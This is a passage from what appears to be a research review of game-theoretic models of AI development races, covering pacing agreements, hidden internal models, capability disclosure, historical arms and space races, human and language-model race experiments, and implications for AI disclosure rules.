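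If the hazard varies, the same limits apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the varying one.

The limits come from what a firm gives up by pacing. Its speed falls by 1 − g. If it paces alone, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α. If its rival paces too, the loss is only (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's slower progress offsets part of it. In the middle region, the hazard is high enough to justify the smaller loss but not the larger one, so a firm wants to pace only if its rival does too.

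With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1.0. At a hazard of 0.9, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Suppose one firm is at the safety threshold, has a lead of 0.1, and considers pacing while its rival catches up. Relative to its current rate of profit, the choice is worth

- 0.370 if both firms pace once they are level
- 0.340 if both race once they are level
- 0.345 if the leader does not pace at all and races from the start

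Giving up its lead makes sense for the leader only if the rival will then cooperate. If safety is too far behind, the leader races even if the rival would cooperate, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and leave the leader exposed to the hazard in the meantime.

Faster safety progress, more patient firms and a higher hazard all favour pacing. The effect of the hazard differs from the result in the preemption model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), where a worse disaster deters no one. Each side in that model chooses only whether to deploy first or second, and a disaster harms it equally in either case.

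Firms that remember past behaviour can also enforce pacing with a threat. Each paces as long as the other does, and both race forever once either stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat works whenever both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing, provided the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. The threat requires each firm to notice a rival's change of speed immediately.

### When firms hide their internal models

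AI companies usually use models internally before releasing them. In the last part of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's newest model stays hidden for a fixed lag, L, before the model is deployed and starts to affect profits and risk. The lag delays the results of pacing and racing equally, so it affects the comparison between them only by hiding information.

Suppose both firms have been pacing and one secretly starts to race. Its rival keeps pacing for a time L and then races too. By then the first firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it never loses because both firms now move at full speed. Its expected payoff, B(L), is the sum of

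- the integral of exp[−(r − α + βg + λ)s] over s from 0 to L, while the rival still paces
- exp[β(1 − g)L] times the integral of exp[−(r − α + β + λ)s] over s from L to infinity, once both firms race

Pacing is worth 1/[r − g(α − β)] to each firm, so it survives as long as B(L) is no larger than that.

In the example, pacing is worth 0.4. The payoff from secret racing simplifies to

B(L) = (1 − x)/(1.5 + λ) + x/(2 + λ), where x = exp[−(1.5 + λ)L]

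At a hazard of 0.75, it grows with the lag as follows.

| Lag (L) | Payoff from secret racing | Payoff from pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.364 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 0.380 | 0.400 |
| 0.27 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.418 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.436 | 0.400 |

Pacing therefore holds only if the lag is at most about 0.27. At a higher hazard, secret racing is less attractive, so pacing can hold with a longer lag.

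| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

These lags have no natural unit, but they can be compared with how fast profit grows. If its rival stood still, a racing firm would raise its profit by about 70% in a time of 0.27 and more than triple it in a time of 0.61. The longest lag that pacing can survive also depends on the firms' patience. If r were 1.5 instead of 3, pacing at a hazard of 0.75 would survive a lag of up to about 0.63.

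Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator who works inside the company. This helps only when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, firms prefer racing even when they can see all of each other's progress, and at 1 or above, they can keep pacing without seeing any of it.

Revealing internal progress also does not guarantee that firms will pace. Joint racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag, even when the hazard is very high. If two firms are level and only one slows down, the other keeps advancing the frontier at full speed, so the first loses profit without reducing the risk. Shorter lags let firms maintain an understanding that both will pace, but the firms still have to reach that understanding.

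### Why more information can have opposite effects

In Armstrong and colleagues' basic model, a race is safest when no team knows anything about capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, faster information can only help firms to pace. These results are compatible because they concern different information. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how capable their rivals are, which they cannot change, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival is holding back, a choice the rival can change in response to their actions.

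The example with capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9 and an enmity of 0.5 shows both effects. If each team chooses its safety level only once, the small lead makes the race very dangerous. If the teams can also see each other's safety levels and respond before anyone finishes, they could agree to stay fully safe and to return to the single-choice equilibrium if either cut its safety.

| Lead | Weaker team's payoff, both fully safe | Weaker team's payoff, one choice | Loss if restraint breaks down |
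|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

When teams choose only once, close races are the most dangerous. But the weaker team also has the most to lose from a breakdown when the race is close, so a small lead can be a reason for restraint if teams can respond to each other.

This depends on how much the weaker team values a rival's success. At maximum enmity, the weaker team gets nothing either when the leader wins safely or in the one-choice equilibrium, so it loses nothing by cutting its safety. Only teams with equal capabilities would still have a reason to hold back, since each would have an even chance of winning. Fudenberg and Koh avoid this problem by letting both firms earn profits as long as there is no disaster. A firm that falls behind in their models earns less, but it still has profits to lose. A race for a single decisive prize would give that firm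 much less reason to cooperate.

Teams also need time to respond, so information about a rival's conduct is most useful early in a race. If a team can make its last cut in safety just before the finish, its rival can see the cut but not respond, and the race is again close to one in which each team chooses only once. The same is true if a firm can turn a hidden lead into a permanent advantage before anyone notices.

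The September model assumes that each firm knows its rival is rational. *Racing to Ruin* drops this assumption, and faster detection can then do harm even though it reveals only rivals' conduct. So the ability to respond is not enough to make information helpful, and firms also need some confidence that their rivals will respond to restraint with restraint.

People seem to react to what a rival does. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players' unsafe choices were linked to their opponents' behaviour, although this was another exploratory finding. The experiment cannot show whether players would have been more or less careful without seeing each other's moves. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing whether transparency and monitoring can interrupt a cycle of unsafe moves before it becomes self-reinforcing.

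In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, firms know how capable their rivals are at the start. In practice, a report about a rival's newest model could reveal both the model's capability and whether the rival has kept to an understanding. If the report showed that a rival believed to be far behind was actually close, a team might cut its safety. If it showed that a close rival was still pacing, the team might keep pacing too. A model of the race would need both hidden starting positions and repeated choices to show which effect is stronger.

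The number of competitors, mainly two in both papers, could also matter. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. In the same model, firms above a critical market size race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed.

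## Would competitors choose to reveal how capable they are?

The models so far fix what each team knows. If teams could choose whether to reveal their capability, their choice would depend on how a rival would respond. In the running example (two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1), no team, strong or weak, gains by disclosing its capability.

### What disclosure costs a team

Suppose a team can prove its capability, x, before either team chooses its safety level. If both teams stay silent, it chooses a safety level of x/2 and wins with probability x/2, so its payoff is x²/4.

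A team that discloses its capability x has to vary its score at random, because the rival could narrowly beat any score it could predict. With a score of k, the team is sure to beat only rivals whose capability is below k, since they can't reach k even with no precautions. The probability of facing such a rival is k/2, and the team's safety is x − k. The product of the two is highest at k = x/2, where it equals x²/8. In equilibrium the team gets exactly this, which is half of what it gets by staying silent.

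For example, a rival with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.40 when it doesn't know the other team's capability. If it learns that the other team's capability is 1.2, it cuts its safety level to 0.05.

Averaged over all draws, the results are as follows.

| Who discloses | Payoff of a team that discloses | Payoff of a team that stays silent | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team | – | 0.33 | 33% |
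| One team | 0.17 | 0.36 | 48% |
| Both teams | 0.29 | – | 42% |

Silence is better whatever the rival does, and disclosure by only one team is the most dangerous outcome of all.

In the basic model, a team that is far ahead doesn't gain by showing its lead, because its rival saves nothing by giving up and so has no reason to stop competing. The leader benefits instead from learning how weak its rival is. A team at 1.8 that knows its rival is at 0.3 can be fully safe and still win, whether or not it reveals its own capability. A team that is slightly ahead has more to lose by disclosing. If a rival at 0.8 has disclosed and a team at 1.2 has not, the stronger team can expect about 0.50. If it discloses too, it gets only 0.40.

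Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2015), in *Information Sharing in Contests*, prove a similar result for two firms in an all-pay auction, where the firm that makes more effort wins but neither recovers its effort. Each firm privately knows how much it values winning. A firm that decides on its own whether to share this information always does better to keep it secret. The reason, which also applies to the race, is that a silent firm that knows its rival's value can match the highest effort the rival could sensibly make, so it never does worse than it would if both values were known.

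Firms might still accept an agreement to share information, since Kovenock and colleagues find that they earn the same on average whether both share or neither does. Sharing also reduces their average effort, from 0.167 to 0.139 if values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

Effort in this auction differs from cutting safety in the race. A firm that learns it values the prize less than its rival often makes no effort, because it couldn't recover that effort if it lost. The weaker team in the race has no such reason to hold back, so sharing information can reduce effort in an all-pay contest but make the race more dangerous.

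The result also changes if the prize is worth the same to both firms but each has only part of the evidence about its value. Sharing that evidence then raises effort and removes all profit, so the firms reject even a joint agreement to share. This case is closer to AI companies exchanging evidence about the value of advanced AI than to their revealing who is ahead.

In the running example, silence is both the teams' best choice and safer than disclosure. This can change at lower enmity. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, where public information is safer than private information, disclosure by both teams also raises each team's average payoff from 0.33 to 0.44. Some teams would gain by disclosing alone. A team with no capability is certain to lose to any stronger rival that wants to win, but at this enmity it still benefits if the rival's AI works. If it stays silent, its expected payoff is 0.17. If it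 reveals its weakness, the rival can take more precautions and still win, and the weaker team's expected payoff rises to at least 0.25.

### Does silence signal weakness?

According to a well-known argument, teams would not keep their capabilities secret for long if looking strong were an advantage and they could prove their capability without giving anything up. If rivals assume that a silent team is average, every team above the average has a reason to disclose. With capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 2, the teams above 1 would disclose first. The silent teams would then average 0.5, so those above 0.5 would disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only the weakest had a reason to stay silent.

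*Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) gives an example from the American Civil War. In September 1862, Confederate forces told John Wilder, the Union commander at Munfordville, Kentucky, that they had surrounded his garrison with an overwhelming force. Wilder had refused earlier demands to surrender and had no reason to believe this claim, so he asked to see the force. The Confederates let him ride along their lines and count their guns, and he surrendered without another battle.

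The Confederates gained by showing their strength because they could get something in return. The basic race has no bargaining, so a reputation for strength only makes a team's rivals take more risk. At maximum enmity, a strong team would rather look weak. If a team with a capability of 1.2 could convince its rival that it was at 0.3, its expected payoff would rise from 0.36 to about 0.59. A team that bluffed would therefore tend to understate its capability, unlike the Soviet Union, which exaggerated its missile capabilities in the late 1950s. The bluff would also be hard to expose, since a team can prove that it has a capability much more easily than it can prove that it has no more.

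Whether competitors keep their capabilities secret also depends on how their rivals interpret silence. Kovenock and colleagues find that if firms decide after learning their own values, there is one equilibrium in which nobody discloses and another in which everybody does. In the equilibrium with disclosure, a firm assumes that a silent rival is exactly its equal and competes as hard as it can. A firm then does equally well whether it discloses or stays silent, so this equilibrium is fragile. The same two equilibria exist in the race at maximum enmity.

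Even when bargaining is possible, a competitor may prefer to keep its capability secret. In Lindsey's model, one state knows how good its alternative plan of attack is and can freely prove it. Doing so gets it a better settlement but also tells its opponent which plan to defend against. When war is not too destructive and a good alternative plan is unlikely, both strong and weak states sometimes stay silent and fight. A weak state gains because its opponent wastes resources guarding against an attack the weak state couldn't make. Because strong states sometimes stay silent too, silence doesn't reveal weakness. States in the model don't choose a safety level, but an AI race has a counterpart to a surprise attack, because a rival that doesn't know what score it has to beat may aim for the wrong score.

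Competitors can also create secrecy themselves. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) model two states that start with no secrets and build up their forces before they bargain. Each state has a reason to keep the other uncertain about how much it has built, even though this can lead to war. Lindsey notes that war disappears from their model if states can reveal their forces perfectly. Arming in this model corresponds to raising capability, and the danger comes from failed bargaining, so the model is more useful for explaining why rivals hide their strength than for explaining how much safety they give up.

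Disclosure can also help a rival catch up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) studies laboratories that must decide whether to publish evidence of a hazard. Rivals can learn from a warning that a line of research is worth pursuing, and an advanced laboratory has more to lose if they pursue it. The most advanced laboratories therefore withhold verifiable findings more often. Outsiders would often be wrong to assume that a silent laboratory had made little progress.

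### When news of progress makes a rival quit or hurry

Showing a lead can drive a rival out if competing is costly. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) models two competitors who must each complete two stages and pay for their effort as they go. Suppose the first stage takes an average of one year at full effort and the second takes two, effort costs 1 unit a year, and both competitors discount the future at 10% a year. Once one competitor has finished the first stage, it will continue if the final prize is at least 2, but the other will continue only if the prize is at least 4.2, because it has more work left and may still lose. If the prize is 3, the other competitor will therefore drop out when it learns that the leader has finished the first stage.

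The same news can have the opposite effect if nobody is sure the project is possible. Completing the first stage proves that it can be done, which encourages a rival that was about to give up. Bimpikis and colleagues find that an organiser who wants the project finished can sometimes do best by keeping progress secret for a fixed period and then announcing it.

Effort here means costly work, and the model doesn't include a choice about safety. If a laggard quits, the leader no longer has a rival and could spend more time on precautions. If the news convinces the laggard that success is possible, the race gets closer. An AI company that demonstrates a new ability could cause either response, and it can't easily show how far ahead it is without also showing that the ability is achievable.

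Visible progress can also make rivals act too early. In Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), *Preemption Games with Private Information*, two firms each gradually improve an invention and decide when to patent it. The first to patent gains an advantage. If the firms can see each other's progress, the fear of coming second makes both willing to patent a less valuable invention. Under certain conditions on the payoffs, the race then ends sooner on average than it would if progress were secret. Secrecy delays patenting because a firm can't tell whether its rival is about to act. If a firm's payoff from coming second doesn't depend on the quality of its rival's invention, the delay also brings the firms closer to the timing they would choose together.

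*Potential Competition in Preemption Games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2010) similarly finds that private information tends to reduce the losses from acting too early, in a model where each competitor's arrival time is secret. To apply these results to AI, one can treat a patent as the release of a system. Early release is then like cutting safety only if the firms would have used the extra time for tests and precautions. If they would have used it to build something more powerful, a later release could be just as dangerous.

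Neither firm in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model chooses whether to reveal its progress before it patents. In practice, firms have reasons to reveal progress early. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, a 2016 paper on research races, lists some reasons proposed in earlier work, such as signalling commitment to the race, persuading risk-averse competitors to leave, and publishing a result so that nobody else can patent it.

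### Revealing capability and giving it away

A team that publishes a test score reveals how capable its system is. Publishing the system's code or explaining how it was trained also makes rivals more capable. In the race model, revealing capability changes what teams know, while making rivals more capable changes x.

In the running example with public information, teams with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.8 face a 60% risk of disaster. If the leader shares enough knowledge to raise its rival to 1.1, the risk increases to 90%. If a team at 1.8 raises its rival from 0.3 to 1.3, the risk goes from zero to 50%.

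Sharing safety techniques has a different effect, because it can reduce how much precautions lower a team's score. Suppose complete safety lowers each team's score by half a unit instead of a whole one. The leader at 1.2 can then stay ahead of its rival at 0.8 with a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4, so the risk falls from 60% to 20%. The leader loses nothing by letting its rival use the technique too.

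Bostrom draws similar distinctions in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thinks openness about safety measures and goals is probably beneficial, but that openness about source code, science, and possibly capabilities could make the competition closer around the time advanced AI arrives. A team might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that slowed it down.

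A leader might still share some of its technology if a rival agreed to restraint in return. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, models a pact in which the weaker state stops pursuing the most dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the pact is based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power.

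In the model, each state decides in every period whether to do research, which may produce a useful discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which gives a lasting advantage to the state that finds it first. Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it passes an older one to the other state, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, both go back to racing.

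The pact lowers risk because only the leader tries out new technology, and the other state receives only what the leader has already tested. Stafford and Trager don't model how much each state invests in safety, but they expect the pact would also reduce the pressure to cut corners.

The size of the gap has an unexpected effect. The following results come from one example in which falling behind on transformative AI is very damaging.

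| Gap (number of discoveries) | Leader | Weaker state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | would share | prefers to race | race |
| 2 | would share | would hold back | pact |
| 3 or more | prefers not to share | would hold back | race |

A weaker state that is very close to the leader thinks it can win, while one that is far behind poses too little threat for the leader to share anything with it in exchange for restraint. If falling behind is much less harmful, the leader won't share anything, whatever the size of the gap.

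A leader could offer money instead of technology, but the gap between the two states would then keep growing, and in some cases the leader would eventually have no reason to keep paying. The weaker state would foresee this and start racing before that point, so the deal would fail from the start. Sharing technology keeps the weaker state close enough to re-enter the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honor the deal.

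Unlike the basic race, this kind of pact gives competitors a reason to reveal how capable they are. In the example, a state three discoveries behind would gain by passing for one only two behind, so the leader would want proof, much as Wilder did. This problem doesn't arise in the model because both states know the initial gap. Stafford and Trager do allow for secrecy later on, and find that a pact can sometimes survive even if the leader can't see whether the weaker state is secretly doing research. In a separate version, it can survive if the weaker state can't see what the leader has discovered, as long as the leader hands over technology on a fixed schedule.

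## Do real competitors behave as the models predict?

Nobody seems to have tested the central prediction of the race models, that the risk of disaster depends on what competitors know about capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues match historical cases to their model, but most of those cases concern speed and spending, not safety. Experiments on AI races show how people react when they can see a rival's progress, but not what they would do if they couldn't. The closest evidence on the effects of information comes from an experiment in which students guessed the colours of cards.

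### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four cases by whether capabilities were private or public and by how far the weaker side trailed a capable leader. The basic model gives the same pattern. In the table, μ is 2, enmity is 0.5, the leader's capability is 1.8, and the weaker side's is either 1.7 (a small gap) or 0.3 (a large one).

| Information | Gap | Laggard's safety in the model | Historical case | Risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues |
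|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | small | 1.00 | South Africa's nuclear programme | low |
| Private | large | 0.20 | missile race of the 1950s | high |
| Public | small | 0.10 | space race | high |
| Public | large | 0.50 | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | low |

A laggard just behind a strong leader is also strong, so it is careful if it knows only its own capability, but it takes far more risk if it can see how small the gap is. A laggard far behind the leader takes more risk if it knows only its own capability than if it can see the gap.

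The missile race fits this pattern poorly. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States took risks because it believed it was weak. But by 1961 it was actually ahead, with 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

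The United States learned in 1961 that it was not behind the Soviet Union in missiles, yet it built up to more than 1,000 of them by 1965. If fear of being behind had driven the build-up, the news should have slowed it, although the government may have ordered many of those missiles before it learned this. The number of missiles also measures spending, and doesn't show that engineers or commanders took fewer precautions.

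The space race began in the same month between the same two states, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a modified version of its first intercontinental missile. Emery-Xu and colleagues nevertheless classify the missile race as private with a large gap and the space race as public with a small gap. This is defensible, because the launch showed that the Soviet Union could build such a rocket but not how many it had. Still, someone who didn't already know the outcomes could easily have classified the two races differently.

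After Sputnik, President Eisenhower gave new priority to Vanguard, a delayed American satellite project. An American launch failed in December 1957, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit in January 1958. Haste may have caused the failure, but new rockets often failed anyway. The timing also doesn't fit the model, in which teams learn each other's capabilities before anyone finishes, because the race to launch the first satellite was already over when Sputnik revealed Soviet progress.

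South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971 and had built six by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the first one thermonuclear, but all six were simpler fission weapons. They say that secrecy avoided a race because South Africa's rivals didn't know how far behind they were. It is hard to see where the small gap was, since the superpowers were far ahead of South Africa and its other rivals were apparently well behind. The explanation also differs from the model's, in which a strong laggard is careful because it knows that it has a good chance of winning. There is also no evidence about how safely South Africa ran the programme.

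The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the fourth case. Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons but chose not to. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this is because everyone could see that the two countries were too far behind to win a race. They also mention that treaty members receive civilian technology and that a state that raced would risk strong international retaliation. Either of these could explain the restraint without the model.

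The Soviet Union is a counterexample from the same field. After the United States bombed Hiroshima in 1945, everyone knew the Americans were ahead, but the Soviet Union raced anyway and tested its own bomb in 1949. Emery-Xu and colleagues could attribute this to high enmity, as they do with North Korea. But nobody has measured enmity separately in these cases, so they could use it to explain almost any exception.

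The four cases therefore provide very little support for the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues call them illustrations, which is fair, but they give no rule for choosing them and offer only one for each combination of information and gap. A real test would start from a full list of technology races and classify each one before looking at how much risk the competitors took, and it would also need evidence about precautions. The paper's clearest example of a safety failure, an anthrax leak from a secret Soviet weapons laboratory that killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, isn't one of the four cases.

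### The atomic bomb and false beliefs

The atomic bomb project is a better example, because its scientists openly worried about a disaster that would have affected everyone. American fear of a German bomb helps explain why the project began and grew so large, reaching 0.4% of US GDP by 1944. Emery-Xu and colleagues say spending on safety fell relative to spending on performance. Their main example is the decision to run the first test despite Edward Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere.

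But Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the test took place in July. Whatever the United States had believed about German progress, it was no longer racing Germany when it took that risk. The war with Japan and the momentum of a huge project more likely explain the decision. The physicists had also calculated that ignition was very unlikely, so they may not have given up much safety.

Both this case and the missile race involve false beliefs. None of the three information conditions allows these, because teams in the basic model may lack information but always know the correct odds. A false belief about a rival's capability can be more dangerous than not knowing it. Suppose μ is 2, enmity is 1, and a team with a capability of 1.8 wrongly believes that capabilities are public and that its rival is at 1.7. It will choose a safety level of only 0.1. If the rival is really at 0.3, the team wins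 with a 90% risk of disaster. The risk would have been 10% with private information and zero with accurate public information.

### An AI race experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online for their race game, and 340 completed it. Participants played in pairs, each as a company, and both players chose a safe or unsafe move at the same time. Payoffs were in experimental units, with 100 units worth £2.

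| Own move | Steps forward | Payoff if rival plays safe | Payoff if rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2 |

Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player who had taken more steps won 100 units, or each got 50 if they tied. A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each pair played at only one of these levels.

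The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but there was no difference. They added the 10% level later and found more unsafe play at that level. (A figure caption in the paper reverses this comparison.) People's attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured with a choice of gambles before the race, did not predict how they played.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. The table compares its main predictions, as given in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), with what people did from the second round on.

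| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe moves, people | Unsafe moves, evolutionary model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 56% | 2% |

People took the danger into account much less than the theory predicts. The model comes close to the human results only if its players give little weight to payoffs and often choose at random.

The tendency to gamble when behind, which gives the paper its title, depended on what had happened in the previous round. In the full analysis, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but only if both players had just played safe. After making an unsafe move themselves, players who were ahead seemed slightly more likely to play unsafe again. A simpler analysis that averages over these situations shows no sign that players who were behind took more risks. This doesn't rule out the effect, because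 unsafe moves put players ahead, so reckless players tend to be in the lead.

Unsafe moves are more strongly linked to the rival's last move. In the simpler analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. But this is probably partly because some pairs were more reckless throughout. In an analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the estimate was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

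In every treatment, each screen showed players both sides' progress, earnings, accumulated risk and previous moves. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a known gap, not how they respond when they learn about a gap or when it stays hidden. There was also no difference in capability to reveal, because both players started level and had the same two moves.

In this experiment, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, while a disaster in the race models hurts everyone. So players had no reason to care whether their rivals were careful, except that unsafe rivals moved faster. In the basic model, a team with low enmity may prefer to lose to a safe rival, but the experiment can't show whether people would reason this way.

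### The same race with language models

Pham and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player race. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so its choices changed far more with the risk than people's did.

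Language models differed in how they responded to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84% and 87% of the time. The instructions mattered much more than a model's position in the race. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

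A language model can also make a sensible-looking move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. This detailed test didn't cover the seven other models, which may well understand the game better.

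As in the human experiment, every player could see the current state of the race, so these results don't test the effect of information either. They might help predict how AI agents would behave if companies let them make such decisions, but they are poor evidence about the companies themselves, especially because a sentence in the prompt can change a model's behaviour so much.

### Experiments that hide rivals' results

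Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024), in *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, varied what competitors could see. In their experiment, 400 students guessed whether most of 15 hidden cards were red or green. Each student could turn over between 5 and 15 cards before guessing, and had 100 turns in each block of the game. Turning over fewer cards allowed more guesses, much as skipping tests speeds up a project, but made each guess less reliable.

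A student's score was the number of right guesses minus the number of wrong ones. Some students earned $1.50 per point. Others competed in groups of five, where the best earned $2.50 per point, the worst $0.50 and the rest $1.50. After the first block, students saw how many cards the others in their group had turned over on average, the others' scores, both, or neither.

Information about the others made competing students less careful. After allowing for how each student had played in the first block, those who saw something about the others made about 1.3 more guesses in the next block than those who saw nothing. The effect was clear only among students who saw both scores and methods, who turned over about 7.4 cards per guess, compared with 8.1 for competing students who saw nothing. Information had no such effect when pay didn't depend on rank.

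Competition alone didn't make students less careful. Without information about the others, students who competed turned over slightly more cards than students who didn't, but the difference could easily be chance. Brookins and colleagues had expected competition to reduce care in every condition.

This is the best available support for the idea that openness can make competitors take more risk. Brookins and colleagues also cite earlier work by Eriksen and Kvaløy, who found that more frequent feedback led to more risk-taking in a competition but less risk-taking when people were paid only for their own results. But the card game is very different from an AI race. Wrong guesses hurt only the person who made them, and turning over just five cards each time gives the highest expected score. The students also learned about past results, which depended heavily on luck and so revealed little about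 ability.

Another experiment came closer to revealing ability. In *Prize Structure and Information in Tournaments*, Freeman and Gelber had people compete at solving mazes and told some of them how many mazes each competitor had solved in a practice round. People solved the most mazes when there were several prizes of different sizes, and this effect was strongest among those who knew the practice results.

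Some participants also claimed to have solved more mazes than they had. Cheating resembles cutting corners on safety, because it raises a competitor's score at the expense of something the organiser cares about. An earlier version of the paper, *Optimal Inequality/Optimal Incentives*, reports that the amount of cheating depended partly on what people knew about their relative positions. This suggests that information about ability can change how people compete as well as how hard they try. But cheating in the maze game carried no risk of disaster for the other players.

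In two-player contests where players choose only how much effort to make, knowing a rival's costs seems to make little difference to average effort. This is weak evidence about safety, because a competitor can work equally hard with or without this information and still take very different precautions.

### Predictions with and without support

The best-supported prediction is that weak or trailing competitors take more risks. Besides the laboratory results, Brookins and colleagues cite studies in which less able chicken farmers chose riskier methods, and mutual fund managers who had done badly in the first half of a year took more risk in the second. The farmers better fit models with private information, since they presumably knew something about their own skill. But another study of fund managers found that the leaders took more risk than those behind.

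Some evidence also suggests that competitors respond to each other's conduct, as Fudenberg and Koh's models require. But no experiment appears to have varied how quickly a player learns that its rival has slowed down, or how much it trusts the rival to slow down too, so the thresholds in those models are untested.

Nobody appears to have tested the most distinctive predictions about capabilities either. These are that teams are safest when they don't know even their own capability, that an extra team can make a race safer, and that whether private or public information is safer depends on μ and enmity. Evidence is also missing on close races under public information, because the AI race experiments let players create their own leads instead of assigning leads at random.

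A laboratory test would be fairly simple. Researchers could draw capabilities at random, pair people up, have each person choose a safety level once, and make a disaster wipe out both players' earnings. In some pairs, players would know neither capability, in others only their own, and in the rest both. The basic model predicts that private information would be much more dangerous than public information with an enmity of 0.1 and μ = 0.5, but less dangerous with an enmity of 1 and μ = 3.3. If the experiment didn't show this reversal, the theory would need a different account of how competitors use what they know.

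## What do the models imply for rules on disclosing AI capabilities?

In late 2026, AI developers know a lot about their rivals' released models, much less about the unreleased ones, and not everything about their own next systems, so no single information condition describes their situation. Disclosure rules also involve more than a choice between private and public information, because they can differ in which facts they cover, who receives the information and when they apply.

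### What developers know about one another

Rivals can test a released model themselves or read the results of outside tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has tested models with and without their developers' help. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen done without the companies' involvement. The public-information condition therefore fits released models fairly well. It may be starting to fit less well, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are also getting harder to measure.

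The leading developers are probably close, relative to the time that full safety would take. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as currently winning, but safeguards against cyberattacks alone probably used up a significant part of its lead of several months. Full precautions against every serious risk would have taken longer, perhaps longer than the whole lead. In the model's terms, Δ may well be below 1, so a leader facing a hostile rival could not be fully safe without risking losing the race.

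The capabilities of unreleased models are closer to private information. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it, and the company's August 2026 risk report described an unreleased "Model 2". According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5.

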